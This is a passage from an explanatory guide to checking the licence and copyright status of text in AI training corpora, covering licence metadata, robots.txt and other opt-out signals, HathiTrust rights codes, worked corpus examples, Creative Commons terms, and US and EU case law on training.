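Two matching records are weaker evidence of a paper's licence if one service copied from the other or both copied from the same publisher's form. All three services agreed for 62.6% of the papers, and Crossref agreed with Unpaywall for another 24.6%. For the remaining 12.8%, OpenAlex agreed with one of the other two, nearly always Unpaywall. The same nonprofit, OurResearch, built both OpenAlex and Unpaywall, so the roughly 71,000 papers that depend on a match between them are worth checking again.

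Kandpal and colleagues rejected OpenAlex altogether. They disagree with Amiri and colleagues less than it appears, because the two teams used the text differently. The Common Pile republishes full documents as openly licensed, so a wrong entry in OpenAlex would put a copyrighted article into a public download under a false label. Amiri and colleagues keep the text in-house and release the code and metadata needed to rebuild the corpus. Their mistakes stay internal, and each one occurs only when two records are wrong.

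Rejecting OpenAlex's licence data makes sense when a team will redistribute the text and has better evidence, such as a licence statement in the paper itself. For internal research, or for choosing which papers to check by hand, it is reasonable to use OpenAlex as one source of evidence among several. OpenAlex alone isn't enough for a corpus that others will download. Van Oort and colleagues took 48 billion English tokens of OpenAlex papers from Common Corpus, nearly a quarter of their English text. If OpenAlex's licence data is as poor as Kandpal and colleagues believe, those papers are a far greater risk than the web pages that van Oort and colleagues filtered so strictly. In the German Commons, OpenAlex accounts for only 0.3% of the tokens.

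The Common Pile has a similar weakness. Its team selected 6.3 million papers from the peS2o collection using licence metadata from Semantic Scholar, another third-party index. These papers make up 27% of the tokens in the team's training mix. The team does not explain why it trusted one index more than the other.

The licence filter also has to match the planned use. About 11.6% of the Lit2Vec papers have non-commercial licences, so a company could not use the selection unchanged.

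### Opt-out signals

An opt-out shows what the site's operator wants, and in the EU a machine-readable opt-out can remove the copyright exception that a developer would otherwise rely on. It does not by itself cancel a Creative Commons licence on the page, and a page without an opt-out is not necessarily licensed.

| Signal | What a site owner can express | What the owner cannot express or ensure |
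|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which crawlers should stay out of which parts of the site | What anyone may do with a page after fetching it |
| Terms of service | Any condition, in ordinary language | A rule that crawlers can read reliably |
| TDMRep | A reservation of rights over text and data mining | Different wishes for each AI use |
| Content-Signal, a line in robots.txt | Separate preferences for search, AI input and AI training | Whether a crawler may fetch the page |
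| ai.txt | Preferences for particular actions, such as training or translating | That anyone will comply |

Robots.txt is the most widely used way for site owners to tell crawlers what they may access. Owners can address all crawlers at once or name them individually, such as GPTBot (OpenAI's training crawler) or CCBot (Common Crawl's). *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) notes that, under the official standard, these rules "are not a form of access authorization". It also explains that the large AI companies now use separate names for the crawlers that collect training data, index pages for AI search, and fetch a page at a user's request. An owner can therefore refuse training while staying visible in AI search.

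Naming crawlers in robots.txt is a clumsy way to say what a page may be used for. An owner who lists individual crawlers has to add each new one. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a replacement protocol, repeats a warning that owners who want to stop commercial training also shut out archives and researchers, because they can't use the file to allow a crawler for one purpose and block it for another. An explicit permission can be just as hard to interpret. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that newspapers including *Le Monde* and the *Washington Post* let in OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others because of licensing deals, so nobody else can treat that access as permission to use the text.

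The site's owner may also not own the text. On the canal forum, the operator writes robots.txt, and neither the author of the stove post nor the photographer can change it. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) lists this problem and adds that page redirects can erase an earlier preference. It also describes newer proposals, including the Internet Engineering Task Force's draft AI Preferences standard, which would add AI-specific preferences to robots.txt. A common vocabulary for these preferences would help crawlers, but it would not give the photographer control of the forum's file.

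#### How the use of opt-outs has changed

The 2024 study *Consent in Crisis*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, was the first to document the rise of opt-outs in detail. It tracked the web domains behind three training corpora. According to the summary in *terms.txt*, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the tokens in April 2023. A year later, they covered more than 5% of the tokens, and more than a quarter of those from the most actively maintained domains. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, one of the three corpora, and often contradicted the site's robots.txt.

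These figures are now out of date and mostly describe large sites. The newest count, in *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), is much broader. It covers 3,445,751 Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites crawled in October 2026. Only 1.3% opted out of AI training, with national rates from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Mehri and colleagues, whose company sells measurements of visibility in AI search, found that 3.2% of 569 startup websites blocked a training crawler and 0.5% blocked an AI search crawler. That difference is unsurprising because startups want people to find them.

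Popular sites opt out far more often than others, so the low rates do not mean that owners lost interest after 2024. Of the 131 German sites in Lawenda's data that rank among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31.3% opted out. *Consent in Crisis* found restrictions on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains with the most tokens, but on only 3.4% of a random sample. A small share of sites can hold a large share of a corpus's tokens, so a reviewer should measure how much of the text comes from sites that opt out.

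The figures for terms of service appear to differ even more. Lawenda estimates that at most 0.092% of sites in any of the five countries have terms that opt out of text mining or AI training, whereas *Consent in Crisis* counted wider restrictions on crawling and weighted them by text. Searching terms pages only for "AI" will miss a general ban on automated copying like the canal forum's.

Many opt-outs are not the site owner's decision. Between August and September 2026, the e-commerce platform Shoptet added a Content-Signal line against AI training to its customers' files by default, though customers can change it. About 60% of its Czech shops now carry the line, and it accounts for 78% of Czech opt-outs on Lawenda's list. Where owners have to switch on a setting themselves, at most 2.1% of a provider's sites use it. The law is unsettled on whether a platform's default counts as the rights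 holder's decision. A cautious developer would honour the default anyway, since the alternative is to ask every shop owner.

#### Why Common Crawl's own compliance is not enough

Common Crawl's compliance with robots.txt does not prove that a corpus built from it respects opt-outs, though developers sometimes treat it as proof. In Lawenda's figures, the share of sites blocking AI crawlers by name that also block CCBot ranges from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. The rest block some AI company's crawler but let Common Crawl copy their pages. A Content-Signal line against training does not stop CCBot either, because it expresses a preference about how the text is used and does not restrict crawling.

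A team that wants to respect opt-outs has to check each site's signals itself and remove the pages that have opted out. Van Oort and colleagues point out that EU law accepts an opt-out in any machine-readable form, and that no available tool detects every form with an acceptable error rate. This is one reason they took only openly licensed pages from Common Crawl.

The check also needs a date, because a site's robots.txt file may not have restricted training when Common Crawl copied a page in 2019 but may forbid it now. Common Crawl's archives include old robots.txt files, so a reviewer can compare the rule on the day of capture with today's. The 2025 study of crawler restrictions used these files to trace changes since January 2023.

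### What to do with the unknowns

After these checks, most of an ordinary web corpus will still have no known licence. A reviewer should record this text's licence as "unknown" rather than leave the field blank, because a later user might fill in a licence such as MIT without evidence. The record should also distinguish this text from text whose owner has refused permission, because the two call for different decisions.

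The next step depends on the planned use. A team that will publish a corpus as openly licensed has to leave out text whose licence is unknown. A team that will train a model without republishing the text may be able to rely on a copyright exception, but should then record which exception and in which country. A third option is to ask the owners for permission. Van Oort and colleagues commissioned crawls of sites whose owners had explicitly agreed. The GPT-NL project obtained about 25 billion Dutch tokens through agreements with news publishers and other partners, and will release only metadata about that material.

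Unknowns can also enter through the tools and models that a team builds on. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a medical text model whose developer kept 1,431 of 2,657 training articles after a strict licence filter. The developer disclosed that the tool that selected passages still used word counts from all 2,657 articles, which seems minor because word counts carry none of the articles' prose. The developer also disclosed that the model started from the weights of an earlier one whose training abstracts nobody had checked individually, so "permissively licensed" describes only the last stage of training.

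Some developers disclose their sources instead of restricting them to open licences. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model family trained only on public datasets. Its developers list the exact dataset versions in a legal spreadsheet and have published a document on copyright policy. They do not claim that this disclosure is legally sufficient, but it lets outsiders run the checks above, which few other models allow.

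### What strict selection costs

Little text remains after licence checks and filtering. The Common Pile's web part held 51 million documents after the manual review. Filters for language, quality, length and duplication reduced that to 6.9 million, or about 14.5 billion tokens. FineWeb, also made from Common Crawl, has 15 trillion tokens, about a thousand times as many. Part of the difference arises because FineWeb uses more snapshots and keeps duplicates between them, but openly licensed pages are clearly a tiny part of the web.

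Strict selection also changes the kind of text a corpus contains. More than 80% of the German Commons comes from its news and cultural sections, which are mostly old newspapers and books. Van Oort and colleagues warn that their corpus has little recent information about the world.

To measure the effect on models, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models (1.7 billion parameters) on 28 billion tokens from each of seven corpora. MMLU tests academic knowledge, and HellaSwag tests common sense about everyday situations.

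| Training text | Status | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | Open, without share-alike | 26.3 | 29.9 | 34.2 |
| Open License Corpus | Mostly open | 27.5 | 33.8 | 35.3 |
| Common Corpus | Mostly open | 27.0 | 33.6 | 35.7 |
| Common Pile, filtered | Open | 29.5 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| The Pile | Unlicensed | 27.8 | 35.8 | 38.0 |
| OSCAR | Unlicensed web text | 27.6 | 40.8 | 39.4 |
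| FineWeb | Unlicensed web text | 29.1 | 48.2 | 42.4 |

(The averages are recalculated from the seven individual scores. Those printed in the paper are one to two points higher than the scores give.)

The Common Pile did better than the other open corpora and about as well as OSCAR, a lightly filtered web corpus. It matched FineWeb on academic knowledge but scored more than eight points lower on HellaSwag. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that links HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports. A strict licence check removes such text, so it is scarce in the Common Pile.

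In 2025 the team also trained two full-sized models with 7 billion parameters, Comma v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T, on one and two trillion tokens. The first averaged 54.7 over 11 tests, ahead of five models of the same size that other developers had trained on a trillion tokens of unlicensed text, including Meta's first LLaMA, which scored 53.4. But that lead depends on the two programming tests. Without them, the first model averages 58.9 and drops to fifth of the six, about a point behind LLaMA. A strict licence check does little harm to a coding model, because openly licensed code is plentiful, but it does hurt a model that works with everyday prose.

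A bigger problem is the size of modern training runs. The filtered Common Pile has about 460 billion distinct tokens, so Comma v0.1-2T was trained on some sources up to 16 times. Its average test score was still 57.4, between Llama 2 at 55.8 and DeepSeekLLM at 58.8. Qwen3 8B, released in 2025 after training on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3 on the tests used for the smaller run. Much of that gap comes from the size of the training run, but a developer who accepts only openly licensed text can't close it by collecting more such text.

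Newer models have the same limit. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma 1.8B, a model trained entirely on Common Pile text. It outperforms the other openly licensed models of its size but does worse than the Comma models and the comparison models trained on text of mixed status. GPT-NL and Soofi S supplement open text with material obtained under commercial agreements. Developers who need recent or everyday language may find it more practical to pay for some of it than to search for more Creative Commons pages.

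## Checking the rights status of library and archive material

Libraries and archives hold a great deal of text whose copyright has expired, and each item usually has a catalogue record with a title, a date and often an author. This makes an archival corpus easier to check than a web-scraped one. An old date is not enough to establish that a work is in the public domain, though people commonly assume it is. The work's status depends on the country, and often on facts that the catalogue omits, such as when the author or translator died.

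### Why age is not enough

In the United States, copyright in older published works runs from the date of publication. In 2026, any book or newspaper published before 1931 is out of copyright there, and the cut-off moves forward by a year each January. In many other countries, including the UK and the members of the EU, copyright lasts until the end of the seventieth year after the author's death, so works whose authors died in 1955 or earlier are out of copyright in 2026.

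Agatha Christie's first novel, *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*, was published in New York in 1920, early enough to be out of copyright in the United States. It remains in copyright in Britain until the end of 2046 because Christie died in 1976. A team in Boston can include the full text in a public corpus, but a team in London that republishes the corpus needs a licence or an exception for that book.

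A translation has its own copyright, with a term counted from the translator's death. Anything an editor adds to an old text, such as an introduction or notes, also has its own copyright. A 1990 paperback of a sixteenth-century play may contain a play that is out of copyright and forty pages of commentary that are still in copyright, and OCR will put both in one file.

Catalogue dates can hide this. A record may give the year the work first appeared, the year of the edition on the shelf, or both. For a periodical, it often gives the years the title ran. Cargnelutti and colleagues found a usable publication date in only 67.8% of Harvard's records, after setting aside periodicals and partly unknown dates such as "18uu".

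Periodicals are hardest to clear in countries where copyright depends on when the author died. A newspaper issue may contain work by dozens of people, and the catalogue names at most an editor. Under a life-plus-70 rule, each signed article has its own copyright term, based on its author's death date. Unsigned articles are easier in the EU, where their copyright normally ends 70 years after publication. Under US law, the date of the issue is enough.

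In the United States, copyright in unpublished letters, diaries and other papers generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death, because the publication rule does not cover them. A letter from 1915 may therefore still be in copyright when a newspaper from the same year is not. Files from old lawsuits contain many such papers, along with a lot of personal data.

### How HathiTrust assigns its codes

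Looking up authors' death dates for a million books is impractical, so corpus builders tend to rely on copyright decisions that others have already made. For books scanned from American libraries, these often come from HathiTrust's rights database.

California Digital Library's *HathiTrust Rights and Copyright Issues* explains that an automatic rule sets the rights status of most books based on their date and country of publication. Books published in the United States before 1931, or elsewhere before 1901, get the status "public domain" (pd), and anyone in the world can read them. Books published outside the United States from 1901 to 1930 get "public domain in the United States" (pdus), and only readers with a US internet address can open them.

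The rule treats dates cautiously. HathiTrust explains how the program chooses a date in an older description, where the US cut-off is still 1928. The program replaces unknown digits with nines, so "19uu" becomes 1999 and the book stays closed. For most records with two dates it uses the later one, and for a reprint it uses the reprint date. It also flags a book coded as American if the book has several places of publication and one of them is not on a list of US cities.

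But the rule does not use the author's death date because, as California Digital Library points out, catalogue records seldom include it. Christie's novel is in copyright in Britain, yet a copy with only a New York imprint would be coded pd and open to readers everywhere, while the London printing would be coded pdus.

The 1901 cut-off for foreign books, set 125 years before the current year, is also an approximation. It works only if the author died within about 55 years of publication. Bertrand Russell published *German Social Democracy* in London in 1896 and died in 1970. British copyright in the book lasts until the end of 2040, 70 years after his death, but the rule would code it as pd. The code is good evidence that a book is in the public domain in the United States, but weaker evidence for other countries.

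The Harvard collection contains most of the common codes:

| HathiTrust code | Meaning | Harvard volumes |
|---|---|---|
| pd | Public domain; open to readers everywhere | 786,964 |
| pdus | Public domain in the United States; open only to readers there | 196,171 |
| cc-zero | The rights holder has given up their rights | 375 |
| Other Creative Commons codes | Available under the licence named | 134 |
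| ic | In copyright | 16,899 |
| icus | In copyright in the United States; open to readers elsewhere | 3 |
| und | Copyright status undetermined | 3,951 |
| (no match) | HathiTrust's system returned no rights data | 71,402 |

Anyone who filters on these codes has to choose the right field. HathiTrust's *Hathifiles Description*, a guide to its downloadable catalogue lists, explains that a separate access code indicates whether users can view an item. The access code for a pdus book is "allow", even though only users in the United States can view it. A developer in Berlin who kept every item marked "allow" would therefore collect books that HathiTrust doesn't show to readers in Germany.

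Other tools group the rights codes differently. GreenGlass is a tool that libraries use to analyse their collections. According to OCLC's *Data element descriptions*, its "Hathi Public Domain" field includes books coded ic-world, which are in copyright but open to readers worldwide. So the safest filter uses the original rights code.

### Institutional Books, step by step

HathiTrust keeps a copy of Harvard's scans under the library's barcodes, so Cargnelutti and colleagues could match the two collections by adding a short prefix to each barcode. They looked up 1,075,899 records and got a rights status for 1,004,497. They accepted the codes pd, pdus and cc-zero, which cleared 983,510 volumes, or 91.41% of the collection. A further 1.57% were known to be in copyright, 7.00% had an unknown status, and a handful had other licences. They then removed cleared volumes that had no text, which left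 983,004 for release.

The 7.00% overstates how much readable text is in doubt, because many of the volumes it counts have no usable text. It combines the 3,951 undetermined volumes with the 71,402 that had no match. About 71,000 records in the whole collection have no usable text, probably in part because nobody scanned the books. Only 506 of these records are among the cleared volumes, and the groups in copyright or under other licences are too small to account for most of the rest. More than 53,000 of the volumes of unknown status must therefore have no usable text, which leaves at most about 22,000 readable volumes of unknown status, or 2% of the collection.

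For users outside the United States, the cleared volumes are a bigger concern. One in five has the code pdus, which does not settle its copyright status abroad. Cargnelutti and colleagues acknowledge that some volumes may still be in copyright in other countries, but call the risk relatively low. They make users responsible for their own legal assessment and offer to review complaints from rights holders. This is reasonable for an American library, but a European developer who republishes the text takes on more of the risk.

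Each volume's record includes HathiTrust's rights code, the reason for it and the date of the check, which lets that developer filter out all the pdus volumes in one step. This would remove a fifth of the corpus, much of it from the early twentieth century, but would still miss books like Russell's.

For *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) reprocessed the released volumes and repeated the earlier rights statement almost word for word. They did not describe a new rights check, so any mistakes in the first check carry over to the new release and to the language models that other teams have already trained on the books. The contract terms on the scans are a separate matter.

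### Wieszcz-XIX: different evidence for different documents

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a corpus of about 3.1 billion words of Polish published from 1800 to 1918. It has 291,655 documents from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, and 2,714 from Wolne Lektury, an online library of Polish literature. Works published in 1918 or earlier are in the public domain in the United States. In Poland, copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so the publication date alone does not establish that a work is in the public domain there.

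Kocur recorded the evidence for each document. For the Internet Archive material, it was as follows:

| Statement in the catalogue record | Documents | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| The holding library states that the item is in the public domain | 271,298 | 84.1% |
| A weaker statement | 2,961 | 8.2% |
| Some other statement | 10 | Under 0.1% |
| None | 17,386 | 7.6% |

The holding library's statement covers 93.0% of the documents. Weaker evidence includes a claim by whoever scanned the item, the archive's own "not in copyright" status, and a link to the Public Domain Mark. Documents with weaker evidence are much longer on average, so the library's statement covers a smaller share of the text.

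Most of the strong statements must also come from one source, because the Jagiellonian Digital Library in Kraków supplied 264,838 of the documents. If its staff assigned the statements by date alone, the same mistake could affect thousands of issues.

Kocur did not check authors' death dates document by document. For 915 documents, the catalogue names a creator who died in 1956 or later, so these may still be in copyright in Poland. Of these, 849 are periodical issues whose named creator is an editor. The true number could be much higher, because 94.2% of the Internet Archive documents are periodical issues and the catalogue does not list everyone who wrote for them.

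#### What the dates missed

The Internet Archive also has a lending library, which includes modern editions in copyright. Kocur checked the source of all 3,978 documents that had not come from Polish digital libraries and found 13 scans from the lending library. The date field had not flagged any of them. Kocur removed these scans but kept 27 user uploads that had no rights statement.

Kocur also searched the text for signs of a later edition, such as an ISBN, a copyright notice or the Polish for "all rights reserved", and excluded 900 documents that had them. The aim was to keep modern language out of the models, but the search also helps find editions that may be in copyright. It takes little effort and doesn't depend on the catalogue. It will miss a modern edition whose copyright page is absent or badly scanned, so it should supplement a check of where each scan came from.

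Kocur filtered the Wolne Lektury material by the literary epoch that the library assigns to each work, which let through recent translations of old books. After training the models, Kocur read the library's records and found 696 translations, of which 79 are still in copyright. Wolne Lektury publishes those 79 under CC BY-SA 3.0 or the Free Art Licence 1.3, both share-alike licences.

Another 11 documents are volumes of Proust that Tadeusz Boy-Żeleński translated in the late 1930s. He died in 1941, so a life-plus-70 term ended in 2011. But the translations are too recent for the US publication rule, so an American user would have to check them separately.

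#### How Kocur released each group

Kocur put the Public Domain Mark on documents that the holding library or Wolne Lektury records as public domain. The release includes the other 20,357 Internet Archive documents without the mark and flags them in a table. The 79 translations keep their licences, and CC0 covers only the compilation.

The full text is on Hugging Face, while the permanent archive holds only a list of identifiers. This lets Kocur delete a document after a valid complaint, which is not possible in the permanent archive.

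This is a good way to label a mixed corpus, because users can see the evidence and set their own threshold. But flagging a document does not make it lawful to publish. Anyone who republishes the 17,386 documents that have no statement is relying only on the documents' age.

### Clearing newspapers by date

For *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026), Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues worked with Boston Public Library on newspapers published from 1795 to 1930. They used the library's date for each issue to select 1,473,635 scans of pages published before 1931, which are therefore in the public domain in the United States. Their software divided the pages into 83.1 million pieces, such as articles and advertisements, an average of 56 per page. Nobody could trace who wrote every piece, and US law doesn't require it. The rights statement includes the same warning as the one for the Harvard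 books, that some material may still be in copyright outside the United States.

In *Open Korean Historical Corpus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) also used dates to decide which newspaper articles they could release in full, but they applied South Korean law. They collected 17.7 million documents from 19 sources and treated texts published before 1963 as public domain. For later newspaper articles and other material in copyright, they released only the title, year, language and a link to the original. They also removed modern translations that websites had inserted into historical texts.

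As a result, 58.1% of the documents have no text in the corpus. Of these 10.3 million documents, 10.1 million are newspaper articles from Naver News Library. The rest come from North Korean sources, and South Korea's National Security Act was a further reason to withhold their text. The documents released in full contain 2.1 billion of the corpus's 5.1 billion tokens.

The 1963 cut-off probably comes from a 2013 change in the law, when South Korea extended its copyright term from 50 to 70 years but did not revive expired copyrights. The cut-off therefore suits articles published in a newspaper's own name, whose term runs from publication. It is less safe for signed work. If a novelist published a newspaper serial in 1955 and died in 1990, copyright in the serial would last until the end of 2060.

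The American and Korean cut-offs are 32 years apart, and meeting one does not establish that a newspaper is out of copyright in the other country. An article published in Seoul in 1960 could be in the full-text part of the Korean corpus and still be in copyright in the United States until the end of 2055.

The two teams also handled later material differently. The Boston release leaves out newspapers from after 1930, while Song and colleagues list links to the articles they could not republish. The list helps researchers see what is missing and find it, but to train a model on the articles, a developer would have to fetch each one, comply with the website's terms and find a legal basis for copying it. Some of the links will eventually stop working.

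### What to do with the unknown remainder

The first step is to find out whether anyone has checked an item's rights status. The label "Copyright Not Evaluated" means that nobody has checked, while "Copyright Undetermined" means that a check was inconclusive. *Rights Metadata*, a guide to library catalogue fields, lists both labels but prints the same explanation under each.

That check may have been automatic. Harvard Library's *Standardized Rights Statements* describes a project that uses an algorithm to label everything in the library's catalogue, and "Copyright Undetermined" is one of the possible labels. A person with more information might still be able to determine the copyright status.

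A team that will publish its corpus should normally leave out anything it cannot clear in the country of publication. For Wieszcz-XIX, dropping every document that has no statement from the holding library would remove 7% of the Internet Archive documents and about 16% of their text.

A corpus for use in many countries needs a stricter rule, such as a publication cut-off so early that no work could plausibly still be in copyright under a life-plus-70 term. With a cut-off of 1870, a work would still be in copyright only if its author had lived for at least 86 years after publishing it. Only 31% of the Harvard volumes with a usable date are that old.

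*Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing* (2026) warns that models trained on older texts do worse on contemporary ones. Public-domain books also make poor test material, because they are often already in large models' training data.

Manual review can recover some of the lost text. HathiTrust's rule is to close all American books from 1931 to 1963, although many lost their copyright because nobody registered or renewed it. Volunteers from many libraries have reviewed hundreds of thousands of HathiTrust volumes and, according to California Digital Library, found that more than half were no longer in copyright. Such review takes a lot of skilled work, so it makes most sense for a collection a team particularly needs.

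It can also help to ask the institution that holds the material. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a project to build a Yiddish language model, obtained a licence from the Yiddish Book Center to train on its digital library. Such an agreement takes time to negotiate and covers only the rights the institution has. A library's permission to use its scans of a novel does not license the text if the author's grandchildren own the copyright, so the record should list the library's permission separately from the book's copyright status.

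A team that can't clear a text can still publish its metadata and a link, as Song and colleagues did. Some literary corpora include only the opening chapters of recent novels, which reduces the copyright risk but doesn't remove it. Both methods are more useful for research than for training because they leave out most or all of the text.

Publishing material of unknown rights status in full with a flag, as Kocur did, keeps the most text and carries the most legal risk. The publisher needs a contact for complaints and a copy from which it can remove documents, but removing a document does not delete copies that people have already downloaded.

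Whichever rule a team chooses, it should record the publication and death dates behind each decision. On 1 January 2027, the US cut-off moves to 1932, and the works of authors who died in 1956 become free in life-plus-70 countries. With the dates on record, the team can rerun its check in minutes instead of looking everything up again, as it would have to if it had recorded only whether each work was in the public domain.

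## What a non-commercial clause or other restriction stops a model developer from doing

Once a reviewer finds a restriction on a text, they need to work out which parts of the developer's plan it affects. Standard licences rarely mention AI training. They set conditions on copying, adapting and sharing, each of which the developer does at a different stage of a model project.

### What each term asks at each stage

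The table below assumes that any Creative Commons licence is version 4.0 and that the developer needs a licence. "Weights" are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. In the last row, the licence is the one on the model being adapted.

| What the developer does | Non-commercial | No-derivatives | Share-alike | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies text in-house to train | Purpose must be non-commercial | Allowed | No duty yet | No duty yet |
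| Publishes the corpus | Purpose must be non-commercial | Unaltered text only, whole or in part | Adapted texts keep the same or a compatible licence | Credit, licence notice and link for each work |
| Gives the weights away | Purpose must be non-commercial | Forbidden if the weights are an adaptation | Same or compatible licence if the weights are an adaptation | Credit if the weights contain the work |
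| Sells access, keeping the weights | Forbidden | Outputs must not adapt the text | Applies only to outputs that adapt the text | Credit if outputs reproduce the text |
| Adapts someone else's model | No commercial use | Private adaptation only | Shared versions keep the same or a compatible licence | Keep credit and notices |

The non-commercial term is the first to apply, because training starts with downloading the data, which means copying it. The licence permits copying only for non-commercial purposes, so a company building a paid product goes beyond the licence before any model exists. Giving the weights away afterwards doesn't make the copying non-commercial if the aim was always to promote a paid service.

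A no-derivatives clause restricts training less than its name suggests. Version 4.0 of the licence lets anyone adapt the work privately and forbids only sharing the result, though version 3.0 doesn't permit even private adaptations. The clause matters more to whoever publishes the corpus. Extracting plain text is probably safe, because converting a file to another format doesn't count as adapting it and excerpts are allowed. Translating the documents, or having a language model rewrite them in cleaner prose, is much harder to defend.

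Share-alike applies only when someone provides adapted material to the public. A company that runs a model on its own servers gives the public the model's answers but not its weights, so it has no duty under share-alike to release the weights, even if they are an adaptation of share-alike text.

Attribution is the easiest term to meet for a corpus if the team kept each document's author, address and licence. Creative Commons accepts any reasonable method, including a link to a page with the details. But a Creative Commons licence ends automatically when someone breaches it, and version 4.0 restores it only if they fix the problem within 30 days of discovering it. Software licences can work similarly. Jewitt and colleagues cite a Milan court's ruling that a company that ignored the conditions of the BSD-4-Clause licence lost its permission retroactively, which made its sales infringing.

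Someone who adapts a model has to read the model's licence as well as the licences on its training data. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, for example, is a language model under CC BY-NC. Jewitt and colleagues found it in an application called ai-gradio that has no declared licence, so a business that used the application would not see the non-commercial restriction. Some AI-specific licences also ban particular uses, such as surveillance or medical decision-making, whether or not the use is commercial.

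### What counts as non-commercial

Creative Commons defines a non-commercial use as one "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Whether a use qualifies depends on the use rather than the user, and some uses are hard to classify as commercial or non-commercial.

Suppose a software company's research lab trains a model on non-commercial text, publishes a paper and releases the weights for free. The company earns nothing directly, but it gains publicity and know-how. The word "primarily" allows some side benefits, so the lab has a decent case that its use is non-commercial if the model and its training data stay out of the company's products. The case is much weaker if the free model is a sample of a larger one that the company sells.

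Suppose a university trains a model on the same text and charges hospitals a fee that covers its server costs. The university makes no profit, but it receives money for access, and the licence has no exemption for recovering costs. It would be less likely to breach the licence if a grant paid for the servers and the hospitals used the model free of charge. Hospitals that use the model to run a paid service would still need to check whether the licence allows them to.

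A developer may pay a commercial supplier for help with a non-commercial project. In *Great Minds v. FedEx Office* (2018), a US appeals court held that schools could pay a copy shop to reproduce teaching materials under a non-commercial licence, even though the shop made a profit. By the same logic, renting processors from a cloud company should not make a university's training run commercial.

Courts have disagreed about what counts as non-commercial use. In 2014 a court in Cologne held that only purely private use was non-commercial, and an appeal court rejected that reading later the same year. Custom terms may define it differently, and some take account of who the user is.

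### When fair use removes the need for a licence

A licence's conditions matter only where no copyright exception applies. In the United States the main exception is fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the work.

The main precedent before the AI cases was Google's scanning of more than 20 million books for a search engine. According to Newsday, the dispute ended in 2016, when the Supreme Court left in place rulings that rejected the authors' infringement claims. But Google showed its users only snippets. Three trial-court rulings from 2025 applied the fair use test to AI training.

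In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train Claude. Judge William Alsup found the training highly transformative and held that it was fair use, as was scanning print books the company had bought. He held that downloading pirated copies and keeping them in a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and Jewitt and colleagues report that the settlement won approval in July 2026. It resolves claims over past conduct and does not license future training. Because the case settled, no appeal court has endorsed the ruling.

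*Kadrey v. Meta* came out the same way two days later, for different reasons. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors produced no real evidence that its Llama models harmed the market for their books. He added that training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in many cases, since a model can flood the market with competing works. The ruling binds only those authors, and it left undecided a separate claim that Meta distributed pirated books while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

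Ross Intelligence built a legal search tool with material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Judge Stephanos Bibas held that this was not fair use, largely because Ross wanted to compete with Westlaw. The tool did not generate text, which limits what the ruling implies for language models. The Third Circuit appeals court agreed to review the ruling and heard argument in December 2025. An appeal decision would outweigh all three trial rulings, so a developer should check for one before relying on any of them.

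The judges also disagreed about what counts as market harm, which matters to anyone who offers text for a fee. Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, but Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost training fees.

None of these cases involved text that its owner had offered free for non-commercial use. A commercial developer who trains on such text has a reasonable fair use argument if it got the copy from the owner's site and its model doesn't compete with the work. Under *Bartz*, the source of the copy matters almost as much as the use, so a dataset like Books3, whose books came from a pirate library, is a poor choice even for a team whose training would otherwise be fair use.

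### The EU's two exceptions

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. Both apply only to lawfully accessible material, which includes pages that are freely available online.

Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that copy works for scientific research. Rights holders can't opt out of it, and a contract term that contradicts it is unenforceable. A university may lose this protection for a joint project if a company has decisive influence over the university and gets preferential access to the results.

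The Article 4 exception lets anyone, including companies, mine works for any purpose unless the rights holder has reserved that right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. Miners may keep copies only for as long as the mining requires, and contracts can override the exception. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

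A non-commercial licence is not normally an opt-out. Creative Commons says its licences should not be read as reservations under Article 4. A company in Lyon may therefore be able to mine an essay under CC BY-NC for a commercial model if neither the author nor the site has opted out. It still couldn't republish the essay in a commercial corpus.

The leading European case on assembling a corpus concerns LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes datasets of links to captioned images. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued because LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock-photo site whose terms banned automated copying. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception. In December 2025 a higher court in Hamburg dismissed his appeal and held that the general exception applied as well, because the site's plain-language ban was not machine-readable by the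 standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy. The higher court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

Developers shouldn't rely too heavily on that last point. Software interprets ordinary sentences far better now than in 2021, so a court could find that the same ban is machine-readable today. The EU's Court of Justice may also change how courts treat training. In *Like Company v. Google*, a case about a chatbot and a news publisher, a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice in 2025 whether training a chatbot involves reproducing the works and whether Article 4 covers this. The Court of Justice's answers bind national courts across the EU.

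### Whether a dataset's terms bind the trained weights

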